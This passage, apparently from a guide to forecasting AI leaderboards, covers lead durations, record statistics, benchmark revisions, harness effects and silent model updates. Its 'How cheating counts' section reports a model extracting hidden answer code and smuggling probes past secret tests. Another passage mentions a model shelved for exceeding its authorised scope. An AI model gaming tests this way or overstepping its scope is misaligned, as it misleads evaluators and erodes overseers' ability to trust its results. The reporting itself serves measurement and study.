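In the last two rows, the rivals' gains are correlated, for example because they all learn the same training method. This helps the leader, even though the rivals' average success rate is still 20%, because their successes are concentrated in fewer futures. Once one rival has taken first place, a second rival's success does the leader no further harm.

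### How long leads last

The formula assumes that new leaders arrive at random, but on Epoch AI's index they seem to have arrived more evenly. Seventeen models took the lead between 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the end of June 2026. The last was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April 2026. The 16 completed leads lasted 49 days on average, almost exactly the same as the median of about seven weeks that Epoch AI gives.

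Random arrivals at a constant rate would produce many short leads and a few very long ones. With a mean lead of 49 days, the median would be $49\times\ln 2\approx 34$ days, and the longest of 16 leads would last about 166 days on average. The longest actual lead, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. That alone is weak evidence of regularity, because random arrivals would produce no lead longer than 98 days about 10% of the time.

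The comparison also depends on leaving out GPT-4, which led for 352 days. Including it raises the average lead to 67 days, and random arrivals would then give a median of about 46 days, close to the observed median. Leads have been much shorter since GPT-4, which is a good reason to leave it out, but a forecaster should keep some chance of another long lead.

Much of the recent regularity may come from one company's release schedule. The six leads that followed GPT-5's launch in August 2025 lasted 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days, and OpenAI released the next leader in five of the six cases. Another explanation is that rivals need time to catch up with a new leader, so the chance that a new release beats it starts low and grows over time.

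If releases are regular, the forecaster should check when each rival last released a model. Suppose each rival in the illustrative case releases one exactly every 90 days. If the forecaster doesn't know the last release dates, the leader's chance of staying first is 46%, close to the original 49%. If all four rivals are due within the 80 days, the chance is $0.8^4$, or 41%. If all four released a model in the past week, none is due before the deadline, so the leader stays first.

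The number of lead changes also depends on how they are defined. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Its later estimates put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which adds another leader.

#### Changes of model and changes of company

A new leading model often comes from the company that was already leading. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the top model on Epoch AI's index changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice, from OpenAI to Google and back.

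The Text Arena has a similar history. DeFi Rate lists Polymarket's winning company at the end of each month from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won through January, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October, so the winning company changed twice in 14 months. Kalshi's results over the same period imply at least five changes of model, if the version of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking counts as a separate model.

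Forecasting which company will be first and forecasting which model will be first therefore need different rates of change. With two changes of leading company in 14 months, the leader has about an 86% chance of still being first after one month and a 67% chance after 80 days. The simple formula gives the same 80-day result if each rival release has an 11% chance of success.

A market price implies a similar rate. On 24 November 2026, with six days left, Google's price on Polymarket was 97.25%. The formula gives about that figure with a success rate of 10%, although prices this close to 100% also depend on trading costs. Both rates are lower than the 20% from Epoch AI's index, partly because month-end results already account for a company's own new releases and for leads it lost and regained. Two changes of leading company are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

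### How often records fall

A branch of probability theory deals with how often a new entry in a series beats all the earlier ones. It is useful here because each new leader on a capability index sets a record.

Without a trend, records soon become rare. If every release is a draw from the same distribution, each of the first $n$ releases is equally likely to be the best, so the $n$th sets a record with probability $1/n$. The average number of records in $n$ releases is

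$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx \ln n+0.577,$$

as Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, explains. Epoch AI's index covered 168 models released since January 2023. A series of that length without a trend would have fewer than six records on average, while the index had at least 18, counting GPT-4. Getting 18 records without a trend would take tens of millions of releases.

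With a steady trend, the record rate stops falling. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied a series $X_n=Y_n+cn$, in which $Y_n$ is random variation and the average rises by $c$ with each new entry. Researchers have used this model for sports and temperature records. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, the chance of a record at step $n$ is

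$$p_n=\frac{1-e^{-c}}{1-e^{-nc}},$$

which approaches $1-e^{-c}$. Here $c$ is measured in units of the distribution's scale, which sets its width. A long-run record rate of 20% requires $c\approx 0.22$, and by the tenth release the rate is already down to 22%. This supports the constant success rate in the illustrative case, provided the trend continues.

A trend's effect on how often the leader changes depends on its size relative to the variation between releases. Franke and colleagues found that a given trend has less effect when the distribution is broad. An exceptionally good model can then set a record that takes many ordinary releases to beat. A leaderboard can therefore have a strong upward trend but few changes of leader if the quality of new models varies widely.

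In the Gumbel case, records are independent of one another, which fits the assumption of random arrivals. In Franke and colleagues' simulations of several other distributions, a new record is less likely than usual just after another record. This could explain some of the regularity on Epoch AI's index.

The theory treats all releases as draws from one distribution around the trend, but AI companies differ in quality and see their own test results before deciding whether to release a model. A company can hold back a weak model or replace it with a better one a month later, so the models on a leaderboard are not a random sample of those the companies train.

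### Shelved models and pauses

Several companies broke their usual release patterns in 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February, 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster who expected the same interval to continue would have predicted two more flagship models by the end of August. But Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News's *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), and released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, after 223 days. A gap at least that long would have about an 8% chance if releases came at random every 90 days on average, and would be impossible if they came on a fixed 90-day schedule.

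Google continued to release smaller Flash models during the gap, so counting every Google release would have hidden the problem. For the Text Arena, the forecaster needs the release rate of models that could take first place.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's other releases continued. A related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was on Arena's web development table by early October, according to IT之家, and GPT-6.2 Astra joined Arena's Coding Index on 19 November, as DeFi Rate notes. After the September news, a simulation would have been wrong either to keep the October release or to remove OpenAI for the rest of the year.

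Companies can release models they have already trained, so a pause in training may have little effect on a question that closes within weeks and much more on one that closes six months later. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but Claude Opus 5.5 was on the Text Arena by early October. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use for its most capable models, which makes delays harder to estimate from the August cases.

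Pauses can also affect several companies at once, for example after a security incident or a new law. A simulation that draws each company's release dates independently gives almost no probability to a quarter in which all of them slow down. The forecaster should also include some chance that a model leaves the leaderboard after its release, a possibility raised by the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

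### Scenario weights

A forecaster can run the simulation separately for several scenarios and average the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends a similar approach for companies budgeting for AI tools. It treats model releases as dated events over the next twelve months, with a base case for announced releases, an upside case in which open-source models take over work faster, and a downside case in which releases slip.

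For the illustrative leader with 80 days to go, the scenarios might look like this, again with invented weights:

| Scenario | Weight | Each rival releases | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | 60% | every 90 days | 49% |
| Slowdown | 30% | every 180 days | 70% |
| General halt | 10% | nothing | 100% |

The weighted average is 60%, 11 points higher than under the normal schedule alone. If only one rival stops releasing models and the other three continue as normal, the leader's chance is 59%.

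The weights are mostly a matter of judgement, because there have been too few pauses to estimate their frequency. Writing them down lets readers who disagree substitute their own, and lets the forecaster update them as time passes. Suppose 40 days go by without a release from any rival. The chance of this is 17% on the normal schedule, 41% in a slowdown and 100% in a halt. Multiplying these chances by the original weights and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of 31% for the normal schedule, 38% for a slowdown and 31% for a halt. The leader's chance of staying first for the remaining 40 days is then 84%, compared with 70% if the forecaster had considered only the normal schedule.

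## When the test changes

Every projected date relies on the scale staying constant. But benchmark makers correct faulty problems, add harder ones, change the software that runs the models and retire tests that are no longer useful. Any of these changes can move a score even if the model stays the same.

### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a benchmark score with an equation that simplifies to

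$$Y=h_{b,v}\big(\theta_m(t),\,p,\,r,\,j\big)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta_m(t)$ is the ability of model $m$ on date $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The function $h_{b,v}$ turns ability into a score on version $v$ of benchmark $b$. The score also depends on the harness $p$, the resource budget $r$ (such as how much computation the model may use) and the scoring rule or judge $j$. Costa calls this an accounting identity and doesn't fit it to data. The identity shows what has to stay the same for a rise in $Y$ to count as a rise in $\theta$.

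Changing the compute budget alone can noticeably affect a model's scores. Amin compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two compute settings, with identical model weights. At the higher setting, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to the value predicted from its coding score.

Costa's equation introduces an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026. The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its 62 models are a selected sample, so its percentages don't describe the whole field. Costa had planned to forecast milestones from training compute, but only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed models lacked a compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a horizon. (The second gap partly reflects which data Costa used, because METR added the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking to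 its chart in 2025, on its older task suite.)

METR's current suite supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). These results share tasks and scoring methods, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 52 independent studies would be. A change to the suite also affects most of the audit's quantitative evidence at once.

### Linking two versions

*Version linking* places scores from two versions of a benchmark on one scale by using models tested on both. The forecaster first collects both scores for each shared model. They then convert the scores to a scale that suits a straight line, such as logarithms for time horizons or log-odds for percentages, and fit

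$$g(Y_{\text{new}})=\alpha+\beta\,g(Y_{\text{old}}),$$

where $g$ is the conversion. If $\beta=1$, the new version shifts every converted score by the same amount. For horizons on a logarithmic scale, this means multiplying them all by one factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. If $\beta$ is above 1, the new version stretches the scale and makes the same progress look faster.

METR (2026) replaced suite 1.0 with suite 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Many of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made cheating easy. METR published 50% horizons on both suites for seven models:

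| Model | Suite 1.0 (minutes) | Suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also moved to different evaluation software, but it says the tasks and chance account for most of the changes. On the new suite, it measured o3's horizon at 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

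Costa fitted the line to seven shared models and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). The interval excludes 1, so a constant shift doesn't fit. In the table, the weak models fell and the strong ones rose, as expected if the scale was stretched.

The finding depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. A plain fit to the table gives a slope of 1.26 for all seven models but only 1.03 for the five released in 2025. For those five, multiplying every old horizon by about 1.2 would fit nearly as well. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, but this test always keeps at least one version of GPT-4. The evidence for stretching therefore matters most for trends that start in 2023.

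Costa's 1.206 is probably lower than 1.26 because it uses METR's August figures, which include the correction of 3 March. That correction removed a penalty that had lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones (METR, 2026), making the trend slightly too steep. The correction changed published horizons without any new test runs.

Human working times are another source of distortion. METR changed the times for 26 tasks in the new suite, and the times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, 80% of the estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't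 rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

### A doubling time carried across the join

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling on the old suite is a step of 1, which becomes a step of $\beta$ on the new suite. The doubling time therefore converts as

$$D_{\text{new}}=\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{\beta}.$$

On suite 1.0, METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, and dividing it by the ends of Costa's interval gives 119 and 162 days. METR's direct fit on suite 1.1, which used a slightly different set of models, gave 131 days.

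If a forecaster uses the new horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, but keeps the old doubling time of 165 days, the projected date for a 16-hour horizon is mid-August 2026. With the converted doubling time, the projected date is the end of June, about six weeks earlier.

Joining the two series without any conversion can do more damage, especially over short periods. These doubling times, in days, each use only two models:

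| Models compared | Both on suite 1.0 | Both on suite 1.1 | Older model on 1.0, newer on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 | 151 | 167 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 | 188 | 90 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the mixed series shows progress twice as fast as suite 1.1 does. Converting GPT-5's score with the fitted line would only partly correct this, because individual models scatter around the line. The change of suite raised GPT-5's score by 55% but Opus 4.5's by only 11%.

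METR revised its chart again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. To carry the 89-day doubling time from suite 1.1 onto the new chart, forecasters need another way to convert between the two. A constant factor is less likely to work this time because some of the new tasks require a different kind of skill.

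### How many shared models a link needs

With seven models, Costa's slope has a standard error of about 0.072. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25. A true slope of 1.10 would usually go unnoticed, although it would shorten a 165-day doubling time to 150 days.

With more models, the forecaster can estimate the scatter better, and a departure of about 2.9 standard errors is enough. Detecting a slope of 1.10 then requires a standard error of about 0.034. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, the number needed is

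$$7\times\left(\frac{0.072}{0.034}\right)^2\approx 31.$$

This assumes that the additional models scatter around the line as much as the first seven and cover a similar range of ability. Doubling the spread of the old scores would cut the required number to roughly a quarter.

Costa's second example needs 23 models by the same reasoning, but it compares six. It uses their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.976 on the log-odds scale, 1.312 on plain percentages and 1.984 on logarithms, so the new test looks like a shifted copy of the old one (a slope near 1) only on the log-odds scale. Even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't show that both tests measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning.

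### Corrected problems

In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

Dropping problems can't explain most of the gap between the 74% projected for September and the actual 97.6%. The May score of 48% was 24 of the original 50 problems. If the seven dropped problems were all unsolved in May, the same answers would have earned 24 of 43, or 56%. Restarting the earlier logistic projection from 56% at the same rate raises its September figure to roughly 80% at most.

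Correcting the answer key could explain more, because models would now get credit for right answers previously marked wrong. A forecaster can't calculate how much it explains from the published percentages. Someone would have to re-mark the answers that models gave before June against the corrected key.

### Two harnesses on one day

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. On launch day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scores of 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. Rival developers can't use the Provider Adapter harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

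In a logistic trend fit, this gap is 6.4 units of log-odds. By comparison, the record on FrontierMath Tier 4 took ten months to rise by 2.9 units, although units on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable. A forecaster who plotted an older model with the Standard harness and Astra with the adapter would mistake a large change in software for model progress.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies, since all their models run under the same conditions. The adapter score is relevant evidence for a question about the best any system can do. A question about whether a model will pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the score, and Astra passed 90% on only one of the two.

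### How cheating counts

A model can pass a task by exploiting a fault in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

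METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between the first and last rows is at least 4.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. The standard rule puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours", so the trend seems to stall, while counting cheating as success makes the trend seem to rise sharply. Discarding the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

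METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its standard rule is reasonable because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but the model might have been able to do it honestly. The result also depends on how many cheating attempts METR finds. Its software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. The wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the harness and the scoring rule affect each other.

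### What goes into an index

Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.3 in September 2026. The index combines many benchmarks, so changing which ones it includes or how much each counts can change the order of models even if none of them are rerun. A trend that spans the change is valid only if the older models also have scores on the new version.

The choice of domains can matter a lot in a benchmark like GDPx, a set of long professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. GDPx covers eleven domains, including chip design, finance and law, but leaves out industries such as insurance and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) defend this choice in *GDPx* by arguing that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where advanced AI earns the highest returns, though another designer could reasonably choose other domains.

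Claude Opus 5.5 leads GDPx with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. But Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Astra moves into first place if cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra in those domains. If all eleven domains count equally, Opus's scores in those three must add up to over 26 points more than Astra's, since Astra leads on average in the other eight.

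Both rankings can be useful. A company that wants help with cybersecurity has to deal with the filters, while someone who wants to know which model is more capable may prefer to exclude them. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, so a question about its leader a year from now will probably span at least one revision.

### A benchmark that loses its backing

A benchmark can lose credibility partway through a long-running trend, as SWE-bench Verified did. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, well above the earlier estimates of 5 to 10%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark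 "Flawed" in September.

Bad tests lower scores, while memorised solutions raise them. A model could therefore cross 90% because it had seen the answers, and the forecast would then be right about the score but a poor guide to coding ability. The high-elicitation forecast by Pimpale and colleagues had put that crossing in March 2026, a month after OpenAI's audit.

Companies may also stop publishing results on a benchmark they no longer trust. The record then stays where it is because nobody submits a better score, and the chart looks the same as it would if AI progress had stopped.

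### Forecasting a test that may change

Benchmark makers can make linking easier by rerunning a fixed set of *anchor* models on every version, but keeping those models available is difficult. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on suite 1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 therefore still combines results from two suites.

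Costa suggests a panel of open-weight models, which anyone can store and rerun. They can't anchor the top of the scale if the strongest models are closed. Weak models are also poor anchors, since a model that fails every task on the new version provides almost no information about the slope.

A second remedy is to keep some tasks unchanged and report their score separately. METR left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged in its revision, so it could have tracked progress on those alone. This would remove the effect of the task changes, but a frozen set becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score or encounter its solutions in training. It also preserves any errors the maker hasn't found. Where questions expire, as on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, the operator has to adjust for their difficulty instead.

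The forecaster can also name the exact test in the question, for example "Will any model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness by 30 June 2027?" Costa recommends stating the benchmark version, model, harness, tools, judge and resource budget. This prevents most disputes about what the forecast meant, but the operator may stop running that version before the deadline, so the resolution rule needs a fallback. Using the last published score makes "no" more likely, because the record can't rise after testing ends. Switching to a successor brings back the linking problem, and cancelling the question leaves the forecast unscored.

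If the question follows the benchmark through revisions, the forecast should include the chance that one happens. Let $q$ be the probability of a revision before the deadline, $p_0$ the chance of crossing the threshold without one and $p_1$ the chance with one. Then

$$P(\text{yes})=(1-q)\,p_0+q\,p_1.$$

METR introduced its time horizons in March 2025 and changed the suite or the calculation three times in the next 20 months. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months is $1-e^{-0.9}$, or about 59%. If a forecaster gives a model an 80% chance of crossing a threshold in that period if the test stays the same and 50% if it is revised, the overall chance is about 62%.

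Three changes are too few to estimate a reliable rate, so the 50% is a guess. Scores can rise after a correction or fall when harder tasks are added. Makers often add harder tasks when models are about to reach the top of the scale, so revisions tend to come just as models are about to cross a high threshold. METR described suite 1.1 as nearly saturated in February 2026, nine months before it added the longer tasks. Forecasters had good reason to expect a revision but no way to know how it would change the scores.

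## When the model changes under the same name

AI companies change the models behind a name, just as benchmark makers change their tests. A model's answers depend on its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), its system prompt (standing instructions the company places before the user's message), its safety filters, its effort setting and the software that runs it. A company can change any of these and keep the name, so two scores for "Claude Fable 5" may come from two different systems.

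*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) separates two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example with new filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. A forecaster who knows about a replacement can treat it as a new model. Version drift is harder to handle because it may change scores a lot or hardly at all.

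What counts as the same model also depends on the question. Models that never go on sale can count in a forecast of the best score any system will reach, but not in a forecast of what customers will be able to use.

### A preview and its release

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with 172 times as much. OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, but solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. At high effort it returned too few answers for a fair score.

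OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. It had tuned the released model for chat and products and gave it less computation per question. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on it. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each difference affected them.

In April 2025, the record for any system was 88%, while the best publicly available model ARC Prize had tested had scored 53%. Whether "o3" would pass 75% would have depended on which model was used.

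Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a similar case from the Text Arena. The version Meta entered ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Its name included "Experimental", but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. LMArena's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, also promised to add the public version. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simulation that started from the earlier leaderboard would have greatly overstated the strength of Meta's public model.

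### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A *checkpoint* is one saved state of a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network attack. The first finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the second finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, so Mythos Preview either tied with GPT-5.5 or beat it, depending on the checkpoint.

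Twice as many successes looks like a clear improvement, but the samples are small. Fisher's exact test takes the nine successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two sets of ten attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3:

$$p=2\sum_{k=6}^{9}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}\approx 0.37.$$

Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap this large 37% of the time, so these runs aren't enough to distinguish improvement from chance. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

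A high p-value doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal, either. A forecaster who started with no view about either success rate should now put the chance that the newer checkpoint is better at about 90%. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older checkpoint had failed all of ten attempts at it, the two simulations together would give a p-value of about 0.07.

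AISI concludes that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of frontier capability. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so the model's name referred to a newer version outside the test laboratory too.

### Silent updates to hosted models

Most people use the leading models through a provider's servers, so they can't check whether the weights have changed. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and found large changes on several tasks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts. The study shows how much can change under the same product name in three months. It is weak evidence for secret changes to a fixed version, because the researchers knew they were comparing two versions.

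Facchini's test is closer to the problem forecasters face. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later. Of the four models from September 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the test. The fourth was still available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. This measures bias in one model, so it can't show how far benchmark scores drift over a year.

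Some changes are accidents. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A benchmark run in those weeks could have recorded a lower score even though the model's weights had not changed.

#### Detecting a change from outside

Running a full benchmark every hour to detect changes in a model would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper method. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these values for the first token of the reply.

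The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in varying batches. The researchers therefore averaged 24 readings for each token and compared them with the next 24:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The researchers flagged a change when $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions.

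They monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a single model offered by a single provider, and found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months.

The rate differs a lot between providers. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, although that record is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 a year. The 35% is therefore not a suitable estimate for a leading company's fixed versions.

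*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from the text of replies alone. This is useful because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that both can appear even at the least random setting. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One of these was confirmed by the public log of a provider that had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different and larger one.

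Both methods detect changes too small to matter for most forecasts. In laboratory tests they often detected a single step of extra training, which would hardly change a benchmark score. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse the model has become.

Repeated runs on one day can also make a hosted model look more stable than it is. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports an experiment in which several models scored the same political items day after day. For every model, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The experiment took place just before the US midterm elections, which may have increased the drift, so the effect may not be the same size for coding or mathematics.

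### Safeguards and system prompts

The reverse of a silent update can also happen, where one model has two names. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners. The main difference is that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Fable 5 changed several times in its first month. At launch, it altered its answers without notice when Anthropic's systems suspected *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another. Researchers objected, partly because hidden changes could distort evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and said it would send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and make the switch visible.

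On 12 June, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as risky. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, and users are notified.

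The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so coding benchmarks are especially likely to be affected. If a share $f$ of the tasks goes to the older model, which scores $d$ points lower on those tasks, the total score falls by $fd$. With $f=10\%$ and $d=20$, that is 2 points.

A two-point difference can decide which model ranks first. In late August, Fable 5 led the coding table of LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly rewrites its questions, with 85.99 to 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) reports these scores and adds that some experts believed Fable's already included the effect of the new classifier. Anthropic hasn't published a before-and-after score that would show whether it did.

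The suspension is a separate risk for forecasters. A model can top a leaderboard while nobody can use it, and a rule that requires public availability would then exclude it. Anthropic still won Polymarket's company question for 30 June, when Fable 5 was offline.

Editing a system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In 2025, modified prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on the social network X three times. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. A benchmark that calls the model directly, without the chatbot's prompt, would probably miss such a change.

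### One model, several listings

Leaderboards often list one model at several effort settings, which control how much it computes before answering. IT之家's tables for 5–11 October 2026 include these pairs:

| Model and Arena table | Higher setting | Other listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | high: 1,504 ± 3 | unmarked: 1,498 ± 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | high: 1,501 ± 4 | unmarked: 1,494 ± 4 | 7 |
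| Claude Sonnet 5.5, web development | xhigh: 1,774 ± 15 | high: 1,715 ± 11 | 59 |

Voters prefer the higher effort setting about 51% of the time for the two Opus models and 58% for Sonnet 5.5. On the web development table, the higher setting raises Sonnet's score by more than the 27 points that separate first and second place.

Whether "Claude Opus 4.6" will be in the top five depends on which listing counts, because this table has one in third place and the other in seventh. Extra listings also push other models down. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 together took four of the top ten places on the text table.

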